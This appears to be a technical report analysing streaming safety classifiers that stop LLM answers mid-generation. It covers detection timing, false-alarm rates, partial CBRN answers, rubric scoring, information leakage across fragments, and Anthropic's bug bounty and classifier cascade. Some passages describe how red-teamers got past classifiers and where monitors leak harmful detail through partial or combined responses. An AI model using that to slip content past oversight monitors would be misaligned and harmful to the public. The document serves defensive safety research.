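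Of the 10,000 answers in the first section, 100 were prohibited. On these answers, the small $k$ would stop about 1,480 permitted answers and miss one prohibited answer, while the large $k$ would stop about 145 permitted answers and miss nine prohibited ones. Precision would be only 6% with the small $k$ and 39% with the large one, because permitted answers are much more common here than in the test set.

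A larger $k$ also lets more text through before each stop. In FineHarm, the dataset used to train the monitor, roughly 70% of the words in a harmful sentence are labeled harmful. A monitor that reproduced those labels would raise ten flags after about 14 words of harmful text. Those words would be a small part of a long set of instructions, but they would be enough to reveal something short, such as a murderer's name.

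### Scoring every tenth token

PGuard, Alibaba's streaming classifier for text and images, can skip most of its scoring. Like Kelp, it reads the activations of the model writing the answer. One version scores each token from the current activations alone, and two others have a memory. The simpler kind of memory is a set of running averages,

$$m_t = \alpha h_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - e^{-1/\lambda},$$

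where $h_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and $\lambda$ sets how long the memory lasts. With $\lambda = 10$, the influence of a token falls to about 37% after ten more tokens. PGuard combines averages with several values of $\lambda$, so some of the smoothing that a stopping rule would otherwise do happens inside the classifier.

With sampled scoring, PGuard updates its memory at every token but computes a score only at every $p$th one. In the classification tests, $p$ was 10, so the score at token 20 also reflects tokens 11 to 19. The next score therefore comes at most nine tokens after any given token, or about 0.11 seconds at 80 tokens per second. If the service also required two high scores in a row, the delay could reach 19 tokens.

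Sampling removes 90% of the scoring, but scoring slows generation only slightly even without sampling. According to *PGuard*, the version with a recurrent network as its memory reduced three models' generation speed by 1.16% to 1.75% without sampling and by 0.90% to 1.09% with it.

Sampling every tenth token might also prevent some false alarms, since a 500-token answer then gets 50 checks instead of 500. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.1% of checks, the share of permitted answers with a false alarm would drop from 39% to 5%. But if errors come in runs of 20 tokens, each run contains two of the sampled tokens, so sampling prevents no false alarms.

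PGuard's flags come in long runs. On the S-Eval collection, more than 95% of the answers flagged by the running-average version had at least 20 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, and about 93% had at least 50. Among answers flagged by the version without memory, only 60% to 69% had at least 50. A rule that waits for two flags in a row would therefore lose very few of the running-average version's detections. It would probably also cancel few of that version's false alarms, unless they come in much shorter runs than its correct flags.

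A service can also have a second model confirm each flag. When the Alibaba researchers tried this on responses to jailbreak prompts, precision rose from 95% to 100% and recall stayed at 86.4%. Recall couldn't rise because the second model only checks responses that PGuard has flagged. These percentages are consistent with a test of 22 harmful responses in which the second model cancelled one false alarm. There is stronger evidence that confirmation helps on ordinary requests, where it reduced the share of blocked responses from 0.215% to 0.056%.

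### On time, late or missed

All five rules catch the answer in the ten-token example, so they would get the same F1 score, even though their exposure ranges from zero to five tokens. Measuring this difference requires a test set labeled with where the harm begins.

*Predict, Don't React* uses 813 unsafe responses from the Qwen3Guard test data, in which people had marked the unsafe sentence. A stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence and late if it comes after. If the classifier never triggers, the response counts as missed. The cutoff is the end of the sentence because unsafe sentences usually open with neutral words, and nobody had marked the exact token where the harm began.

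This definition is generous. Suppose the reading app's model writes "The murderer is the gardener, whom the author hides in plain sight from the first page", and the classifier stops it at "page". The stop counts as on time, even though the user learned who the culprit was eleven words earlier. A stop at "The murderer", before the culprit is named, would also count as on time.

StreamGuard, which forecasts harm, did slightly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which detects harm already in the text. The last column of the table repeats the false-alarm rates on XSTest-Resp, a set of permitted answers that resemble dangerous ones. The bottom two rows show two versions of StreamGuard, one trained on the most harmful of the sampled continuations and the other on the least harmful.

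| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard-8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard-8B, maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard-8B, minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard stopped about 753 responses on time and 20 late, and missed 40. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 731 on time and 18 late, and missed 64. StreamGuard's advantage therefore came from missing fewer responses, since both classifiers stopped between 97% and 98% of their caught responses on time. This measure doesn't distinguish a stop at the start of the sentence from one at the end, so it may miss improvements in timing, where one might expect forecasting to help most.

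All 813 responses are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect result. The table therefore includes a false-alarm column. Training on the maximum raised on-time stops by 2.5 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms by 2.3 points.

A larger problem is that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, which leaves only about 73 in which the harm starts later. StreamGuard stopped about 60 responses late or not at all, and the published results don't show how many of them were among the 73. It could have been on time for anywhere from 18% to 100% of the responses with later harm. The test therefore provides very little evidence of how well StreamGuard handles an answer that starts with several harmless paragraphs.

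The time each check takes matters less. The classifiers in the paper took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, always less than Llama 3 8B took to generate one token. In a similar setup, the $v\,d$ term of the exposure formula would be less than one token, and nearly all of the exposure would come from late recognition.

### Early in the answer is not early in the harm

Li and colleagues report that their monitor matches full-text classifiers "by only seeing the first 18% of tokens in responses on average". It detected about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and more than 80% within the first 30%.

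The 18% figure can apply only to harmful responses that the monitor stops. The monitor has to read a permitted response to the end before clearing it, so it can't reach the reported F1 score after reading only 18% of the text.

It is also a share of the response, not a distance from the onset. Consider three stops in harmful answers of 400 words each:

| Harm begins at word | Answer stopped at word | Share of the answer read | Harmful passage shown |
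|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 18% | 72 words |
| 200 | 72 | 18% | none |
| 200 | 210 | 52.5% | 11 words |

The two answers stopped at 18% score equally well on this measure, though one exposed 72 words of a harmful passage and the other was stopped 128 words before any harmful text. The last answer scores worst, but an operator who wanted to stop only actual harm would prefer it to the other two.

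Harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly over the responses, so many responses must contain some near the beginning. The average harmful response has about 416 words, about 136 of them labelled harmful. Stopping after 18% of that response would let through about 75 words, including about 25 labelled harmful. If the harm started halfway through, a monitor that waited for it couldn't stop before the 50% mark.

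The early-interception figures in *PGuard* need the same caution. The researchers replayed the scores of the versions with a memory and noted where each harmful response first crossed the threshold. Of the detected responses, 86.3% crossed it in the first 10% of their tokens, and 92.3% in the first 20%. These percentages exclude missed responses. If a classifier caught 80% of the harmful responses, for example, 86.3% of those would be only 69% of the total.

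The replay also scored every token, while the paper's F1 scores come from scoring every tenth token. A service would have to choose between the two results, and checking every token might raise more false alarms. PGuard's memory already contains the prompt when the answer begins, so some of the very early flags may be reactions to a harmful request rather than to anything in the answer.

### NExT-Guard

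The timing tests so far either use responses in which the harm often comes early or don't record where it begins. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares stopping points with harm onsets that people marked token by token. It also proposes a streaming classifier that needs no token labels and, according to the paper, no training.

NExT-Guard is based on the idea that a full-text classifier must already build up evidence of harm as it processes text, even though it was trained to classify the text only at the end. It extracts this evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as violence.

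The next step is to find the features that indicate harm. For every answer in a labelled collection, the method takes each feature's highest activation at any token. It then compares the harmful answers with the safe ones:

$$w_j = \frac{A_j^{\text{harmful}} - A_j^{\text{safe}}}{D_j^{\text{harmful}} + D_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

$A_j$ and $D_j$ are the average and standard deviation of feature $j$ over answers of one kind, harmful or safe. A feature that averages 6 in harmful answers and 2 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, gets $w_j = 1$. One that averages 5 and 4, with standard deviations of 2 and 2, gets 0.25.

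NExT-Guard keeps the features with the highest values, typically 32. At each token it multiplies their activations by these values and adds up the results. If the two features in the example have activations of 5 and 4, they contribute $1 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 4 = 6$ to the total. The service ends the answer at the first token whose total exceeds a threshold.

The method involves some training, although it is described as "training-free". It uses answers with one label each to choose features and weights, which is a simple kind of training. It also needs a trained autoencoder. Fang and colleagues say that public ones will do, but they describe training one on Qwen3Guard's full-text classifier for their experiments. The method doesn't need token labels or any change to the underlying model.

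The full-text classifier may not be essential either. Fang and colleagues also tried features from the middle or late layers of the ordinary Qwen3-8B model, which was not trained as a classifier, and F1 stayed between 80 and 85. This suggests that much of the evidence comes from general language training, which weakens the idea that safety classifiers have a hidden skill.

On three collections of answers, NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best trained streaming classifier. All of the lead came from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and no other model exceeded 63.7. It trailed the same trained classifier by 3.4 points on BeaverTails and was almost level with it on Aegis2.0. The labelled answers used to choose NExT-Guard's features came from public safety collections, so it may have had an advantage in matching one collection's definition of harm.

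### Foresight or a reaction to keywords

To compare timing, Fang and colleagues took 300 responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Annotators marked the tokens with explicitly risky content, and the first marked token was the onset. The researchers then plotted where in the response each classifier first triggered.

NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like the points where unsafe content began. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor stopped noticeably more responses near the beginning, before any unsafe content had appeared. Fang and colleagues conclude that the token labels taught both classifiers to react to single alarming words.

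A match between the distributions of harm onsets and stopping points is weaker evidence of good timing than it seems. Suppose harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another, and a classifier stops the first at 80% and the second at 20%. The distributions match perfectly, although the first stop is far too late and the second far too early. Measuring the distance from onset to stop in each response would have shown whether the stops were well timed.

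The early stops also don't prove that the classifier reacts to keywords. All 300 responses turned out unsafe, so a classifier that predicted harm perfectly would stop them early too. Telling the two apart requires permitted answers that contain the same alarming words. In the reading app, a classifier that predicts harm might stop "The murderer is the" but would let "The murderer appears in chapter two, and I won't say who it is" continue, while one that reacts to the word "murderer" would stop both.

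There is some evidence that a monitor can react before harmful content appears. Li and colleagues describe a response that first calls poaching illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and offers determined readers a step-by-step guide. Their monitor reacted to "However", a harmless word that marked the change of direction. This is only one example, and most of the monitor's stops came at nouns and verbs, as expected from labels that mark only content words.

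The monitor's early stops may also result from its labels, which mark content words throughout a harmful sentence, including those before the explicit part. Fang and colleagues' annotators marked only explicit content, so a monitor that followed its own labels perfectly would still seem to stop early by their standard. This explanation fits Qwen3Guard-Stream less well, because its labels are meant to start where the text itself becomes harmful.

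False-alarm rates test the keyword explanation more directly, and they don't favour NExT-Guard. *PGuard* reports results for all three classifiers on permitted responses from XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections designed to provoke false alarms, and on responses from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Classifier | False alarms on XSTest and OR-Bench (average) | Responses flagged in WildChat |
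|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 44.1% | 8.1% |
| Streaming Content Monitor (7B) | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.45% | 1.9% |

A competing system's developers ran the comparison. They had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold themselves because no official setting was available, and they ran it on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. But a badly chosen threshold should also have worsened its results on WildChat, where it flagged slightly less than the monitor did. Its errors were mostly on harmless responses that look dangerous.

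NExT-Guard's design may explain this. The method selects features by their highest activation at any single token, so one strong activation is enough to end an answer. Fang and colleagues designed it this way because they assume that specific keywords or short phrases often trigger safety risks.

Qwen3Guard-Stream stops early and raises few false alarms, so it seems to anticipate harmful content more than it reacts to keywords, probably with help from the user's prompt. Fang and colleagues show examples in which isolated words trigger it, however, so it does rely partly on keywords. The smallest version seems more prone to this, since it refused 28% of permitted requests in the FreoStream tests. The monitor is harder to judge, because it stops early but also flags a fair number of harmless responses, as a classifier that reacts to keywords would.

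## Why partial answers about CBRN weapons are a concern

The exposure formula counts tokens regardless of what they contain. Fifty tokens of an insult and fifty tokens of instructions for a weapon add up to the same exposure, but the instructions are more worrying because the service can't take them back and the reader can go on using them.

The decisive detail may also come early, because models often answer a question before explaining the answer. If the first paragraph contains the choice that the user couldn't have made alone, a classifier that stops the response at the start of the second paragraph withholds only the explanation.

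A user may also collect partial responses to several related questions. Together these may cover most of a topic, even if each is too small to matter alone. A classifier that reads only the current answer can't take the others into account.

How likely a partial response is to help somebody with a weapons project depends on what that person still needs.

### Novices and people who lack one piece

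Sharma and colleagues think a model would give a non-expert significant uplift only if three conditions were met. The person must be able to get accurate information reliably, because non-experts usually can't check scientific claims themselves. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions on which the person needs guidance. Its answers must also be highly detailed, correct and specific, because general knowledge isn't enough. The researchers present these conditions as their judgement and don't test them.

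Partial responses meet these conditions poorly. Most lack detail, and they are also less reliable for a novice, who may not know what is missing. Someone whose bread recipe breaks off after the dough has risen will know to bake it, but with an unfamiliar process, the same person might not know whether the missing text was an essential warning or a closing remark.

The conditions don't fit someone who already has nearly all the information they need. Suppose a professional baker knows a whole recipe except the oven temperature. She needs only one answer, so it doesn't matter whether the model would answer other questions. She can also tell from experience whether 230 °C is plausible. A partial response that includes the temperature helps her as much as the full answer would.

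A trained scientist stuck at one point of a weapons project would be in a similar position. Such people are presumably far rarer than novices, and they have other ways to find the missing piece, such as the scientific literature or their own experiments. A model adds little if they would soon have found it anyway. But if the piece is hard to find elsewhere, a single partial response could matter more to them than dozens would to a novice.

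### Rubric scores

Testers need some way to measure how much of a harmful answer a response contains. Sharma and colleagues use a rubric, a list of points that they would expect in such an answer. They build and apply it in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, answers the question five times.
2. A language model lists the key phrases in each answer and groups them by topic. An answer typically covers between 8 and 18 topics.
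3. A language model combines the five lists into one rubric.
4. A grader gives the response one point for each topic on which it contains a matching phrase.

The researchers then compare the score with the average score of the helpful-only answers. In their bug bounty, a response counted as a successful jailbreak if it scored at least half that average. Cunningham and colleagues used the same threshold of half the detail for their human testers.

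A response with half the detail of a helpful-only answer usually covers only about a third of the rubric, because the helpful-only answer itself covers about two-thirds of the topics in the combined list. If a rubric for baking bread had 12 topics and the helpful-only answers covered 8 on average, a response would need only 4 to reach half the detail. For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues lowered the threshold to a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two topics, but a language model also had to confirm that the response answered the question.

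Every topic is worth one point, regardless of its importance. A response that covered flour, water, kneading and rising would score four points and pass the half-detail threshold, although the professional baker would learn nothing from it. A partial response that contained only the oven temperature would score one point and count as a failed attack, even though that was all she wanted to know.

The score also doesn't depend on which parts of the process earn the points. A response that stops a third of the way through and a vague but complete one can both score 4, though they leave a novice with different problems. The partial response may describe the first four topics thoroughly and leave out the rest, while the vague one may touch on four topics from the whole process.

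Rubric scores can also be too high. Some testers earned points by getting the model to write very long responses, and others by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues believe many responses with fairly high scores were much less useful than the helpful-only answers. They also acknowledge that their grading did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from information someone could act on. Because the rubric comes from a model's answers, a response may also earn points for repeating that model's mistakes.

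Despite these problems, the bug bounty produced one sign that partial responses can contain a lot of detail. The software error described earlier, which let up to 128 tokens through after a flag, made one report look like a universal jailbreak, meaning that its answers reached the half-detail threshold on all ten questions. Since the researchers blamed the error for this result, at least some of those answers were presumably partial responses that reached the threshold only because of the extra tokens.

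### A project with many steps

Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to connect rubric scores to uplift. They imagine a project that needs $N$ steps in sequence and fails if any step fails. They assume a person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise.

They then estimate what an attacker could get from the guarded model. Their most successful tester, counting all of that person's reports together, got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. They therefore assume a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is

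$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77,$$

and the chance of completing the project is $0.77^N$. Without safeguards, it is $0.95^N$.

These assumptions already give partial answers some value. A simpler calculation, which is not in the paper, shows their contribution more clearly. Suppose a full answer always leads to success. If partial answers never help, the chance of completing ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. If partial answers are enough half the time, the chance per step rises to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and the chance of completing all ten rises to $0.8^{10}$, or about 10.7%, which is about 18 times as high.

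The contribution is nearly as large under the paper's own assumptions. In the last column of the table, a half-detailed answer is no better than almost no information, so the person completes the step only 5% of the time.

| Steps | No safeguards | With safeguards | With safeguards, if partial answers were useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 3 | 86% | 46% | 21% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 0.5% |
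| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |

With safeguards in place, partial answers raise the chance of completing ten steps from 0.5% to 7.3%. A classifier's protection therefore depends heavily on how much the user learns before each response is stopped, even if the full answers it prevents stay the same.

The safeguards give the most protection on long projects. Sharma and colleagues say they reduce the chance of completing 50 steps by five orders of magnitude, though multiplying out the probabilities gives a factor of about 36,000. But the first row applies to someone who lacks only one piece, and there the safeguards reduce the chance of success only from 95% to 77%.

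The researchers think that 60% and 40% overstate what most attackers could achieve. The figures come from the best of more than a hundred participants, and testers learned which of their answers had passed the half-detail threshold, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The figures also cover only attackers who get at least half the detail. A classifier that stops an answer early may leave the user with much less, and the chance of completing the step would then be closer to 5% than to 50%.

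### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Sharma and colleagues say that real scientific work doesn't follow this pattern, and they call the calculation illustrative. A few variations, not from the paper, show how much the assumption matters for a ten-step project.

Suppose that 60% of attackers have a method that gets a full answer to every question, and the other 40% get half-detailed answers to every question. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of completing any one step is still 77%. But the share who complete the whole project is now

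$$0.6 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.4 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 36\%,$$

instead of 7.3%. This is why a universal jailbreak is so much worse than a collection of unrelated successes.

Differences in difficulty between steps have the opposite effect. If the chance of success is 95% at five steps and 59% at the other five, the average is still 77%, but the chance of completing all ten falls to 5.5%. The questions in the bug bounty varied in difficulty. Only four reports reached half the detail on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

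People can also retry a failed step. Sharma and colleagues expect that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking further questions. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing it rises to $1 - 0.23^2 \approx 0.95$, and the chance of completing every step rises to about 58%. This assumes that the person notices the failure, is able to make a second attempt, and gets help that doesn't repeat the first mistake. Those are big assumptions for a novice, but more reasonable for a trained scientist.

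So 7.3% wouldn't be a useful estimate of the real risk even if the probability for each step were right. But the calculation helps explain why a safeguard that often fails on single questions can still obstruct a long project.

### Attacks that count as stopped

A test can leave out the value of partial answers, depending on how researchers count successful attacks. In their tests on stored exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the answer was flagged at any point. They acknowledge in a footnote that this "may underestimate the attack success rate".

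The grader judged only the model's full answer. If a classifier flagged a harmful answer at token 950 of 1,000, the result would not show whether the first 950 tokens were already harmful.

Partial responses could change the results substantially because the reported success rates are low. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, or roughly 100 out of 7,000. If another 100 of the attacks counted as stopped had already delivered a harmful partial response, the real success rate would be twice as high.

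Sharma and colleagues checked for harmful partial responses in one of their automated tests. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks. For each attack that got past the input classifier but not the output classifier, the researchers cut the answer at the token where the output classifier's score crossed the threshold. They had a language model compare the partial response with a helpful-only answer. It judged 117 of the partial responses harmful, which is 1.17% of all attacks.

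The researchers conclude that the system nearly always stops harmful answers early enough. But only about 330 attacks got past the system, so counting the 117 answers it stopped too late increases the number of failures by at least a third. The 10,000 attacks also include some that the input classifier blocked, for which the user would have received no answer. Among answers that the output classifier stopped, the share stopped too late must therefore be higher than 1.17%, but the paper doesn't give the number needed to calculate it.

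The true count could also be higher than 117. The test cut each answer exactly at the flag, so it left out any tokens that a service would send while the check was running. The grader compared each partial response with a complete answer, so it may not have counted some that contained one important detail and little else. A service that held back enough tokens could avoid some of these failures, but the test didn't include a buffer.

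### Measuring what fragments reveal together

Both of these tests judge one answer at a time. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure for a whole set of answers. They start with a question $q$ whose correct answer $a^*$ should stay secret. They then compare how strongly a reader believes in $a^*$ before and after seeing $h$, the information taken from all the model's answers. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

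$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}$$

Here $p(a^* \mid q)$ is the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer before the exchange, and $p(a^* \mid h, q)$ is the probability afterwards. In the paper, the reader is another language model, so the researchers can measure these probabilities.

For example, a novel in the reading app from earlier has six suspects, and a user who hasn't read the ending considers each equally likely to be the murderer. The user then receives three partial responses, each of which rules out some suspects without naming the gardener.

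| Responses read | Suspects left | Belief that it was the gardener | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 17% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 1.79 |

A classifier that only looked for the murderer's name would pass all three responses, but together they reveal who the murderer is. It doesn't matter for the formula whether each response was complete or the service had cut it off.

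Multiplying the logarithm by the reader's updated belief reduces the weight of changes that leave the reader unconvinced. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same. After the multiplication, the leakage is 0.02 in the first case and 1.98 in the second.

Many questions have more than one prohibited answer, and a service may respond differently each time. For these cases, Glukhov and colleagues define the expected leakage,

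$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h, q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid h, q)}{p(a \mid q)}\right],$$

where $A_q$ is the set of prohibited answers and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the responses that the service might give. The sum leaves out permitted answers, so a reader who becomes certain of one of those doesn't add to the leakage.

Unlike a rubric score, this measure depends on what the reader already knew. If the professional baker already considers the correct temperature 90% likely, a response leaks only 0.11 by confirming it. If she had thought it 5% likely, the same response would leak 3.00.

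Leakage would be hard to measure on a live service, because the operator doesn't know what users believe. Most practical questions also don't have a short list of possible answers. And leakage measures belief, not ability. Someone can be certain how to knead dough and still do it badly, and the difference between belief and ability may be large for laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with novices

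In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

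Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

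In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with access to the models also got further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step.

The trial gives some support to the conditions that Sharma and colleagues set for uplift. The models often gave participants wrong technical details, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognise an incorrect or incomplete response. Receiving more text didn't clearly help either. On the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes for this analysis, heavy users of the models were not significantly more successful than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as their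 most helpful resource.

But the trial didn't test partial responses, because the researchers used models without safety classifiers that could cut off an answer. Partial responses would probably help the same people using the same models even less than full ones did, but the uncertainty about how much the full answers helped also applies to partial ones. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more helpful. The clearest sign of a benefit was that people got further through the steps without finishing. A partial response might provide some of the same help if the text before the stop covers the beginning of a process.

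### What a stronger model does for experts

The evidence about trained people suggests the opposite, though it comes from a developer's tests of its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, gives the company's assessment that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but said this was much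 less clear than for earlier models.

Some of the results suggest why partial responses might be more useful to experts. In the chemical tests, people with more expertise benefited more from the model. Testers also found that the model presented numbers with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. They could only tell the difference by working out the numbers independently. An expert may be able to do that for the one number in a partial response, but a novice probably can't.

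Specialists didn't always do better, however. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The model seems to have made up for missing specialist knowledge, at least for people who already had a lot of training.

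These results don't show that a trained person could do much with a partial response. Anthropic chose to test long tasks with many steps rather than single questions and answers, and its human trials used a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Participants could ask follow-up questions and correct the model over many hours. An expert whose answers keep stopping midway might lose most of that benefit, or might need only one partial answer. Researchers could test this by giving some experts full answers and others the same answers cut off where a classifier would have stopped them. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Anthropic made that comparison.

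## Complete safeguard systems under human testing

Unlike a stored attack, a person can reword a blocked request and try again. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, a practice called red teaming, to find out what determined people could get from a working system. Graders score the text that the testers submit, including any partial responses.

### The 2025 bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications for their bug bounty and invited 405 people. They estimate that 183 of these were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The testers tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions while an input classifier and an output classifier, both built from the same model, guarded it. The researchers estimate that testers spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

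A successful report could earn up to $15,000. The testers knew the system's design, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, although nine contained more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five passing answers.

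The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Since a system that refused everything would also have withstood the bounty, the result shows that classifiers can hold off skilled attackers if the developer accepts a false-alarm rate too high for any public service.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a second version with new thresholds and many more examples of permitted text. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which they describe as not statistically significant. But this version screened only for chemical-weapons content. When they applied the same method to the broader rules from the bounty, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

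Neither version went through the bounty. The chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of automated attacks of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The researchers tested the broader version by replaying prompts from the bounty, which participants had written to beat a different system.

### What the output classifier adds

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts against the model with different layers of protection.

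| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Of every 1,000 prompts, about 140 succeeded against safety training alone. The input classifier stopped 120 of those, and the output classifier stopped 15 of the remaining 20. So the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that reached it, but only about a tenth of those that got past safety training.

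This probably understates what an output classifier can do. The researchers didn't test one without an input classifier, so it might have caught many of the 120 as well. The input classifier was also part of a very strict system, and a more lenient one would have left more for the output classifier to catch. Even the unprotected model gave a successful answer to only 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because testers had reworded so many of the questions.

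### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. Sharma and colleagues report 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

No participant succeeded in the first five days, but four did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal.

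The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. As in the bounty, they learned which of their answers were detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have updated them after the first successful attack.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak applies only to the prototype with the 44% refusal rate. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the demo system, so it is hard to know whether looser thresholds explain the different result. The demo also had fewer questions, on a narrower subject.

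### Judging the answer together with the prompt

For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the user's prompt, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. It then processes the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, reusing its stored calculations for the prompt.

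Cunningham and colleagues reused their input classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, as an exchange classifier by giving it the model's answers as well as the users' prompts. It refused only 0.038% of real users' traffic, even though Li and colleagues' full-text classifiers had raised many false alarms when judging text as it grew. It probably helps that ordinary conversations rarely touch on topics close to CBRN weapons.

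In human testing, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious findings per attempt as the older design. Some of this improvement may have come from the classifier's size rather than its access to the prompt. It is a Haiku-sized model that replaced a smaller output classifier, which is why the cost of the safeguards rose by 50%, and it might have caught more attacks even if it had read only the answers. To isolate the benefit of the prompt, the researchers would have had to test the same classifier with and without it.

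### The cascade, step by step

Running a large classifier on every exchange is wasteful when almost all exchanges are harmless. A cascade uses a cheap classifier to decide which exchanges the expensive one should read. The version that Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, works like this:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe scores every exchange from the model's own activations. These already reflect the prompt as well as the answer, so the probe is an exchange classifier too.
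2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier reads it. This happens to about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two logits (raw scores) and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

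The formula for the last step is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The second classifier can override the probe only if its logit is negative enough. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, and the system blocks anything above 0. (The paper doesn't publish the real threshold.) If the second classifier's logit is −3, the combined score is $1.1 - 1.35 = -0.25$, and the answer continues. If it is −2, the score is $1.1 - 0.9 = 0.2$, and the answer stops, even though the second classifier classified the exchange as harmless.

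Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 go to the second classifier and about 50 end in a refusal. The probe can escalate many harmless exchanges by mistake, because a mistaken escalation only uses some extra computation and the user still gets an answer. But it must miss very few harmful exchanges, since the second classifier never checks those that the probe scores low.

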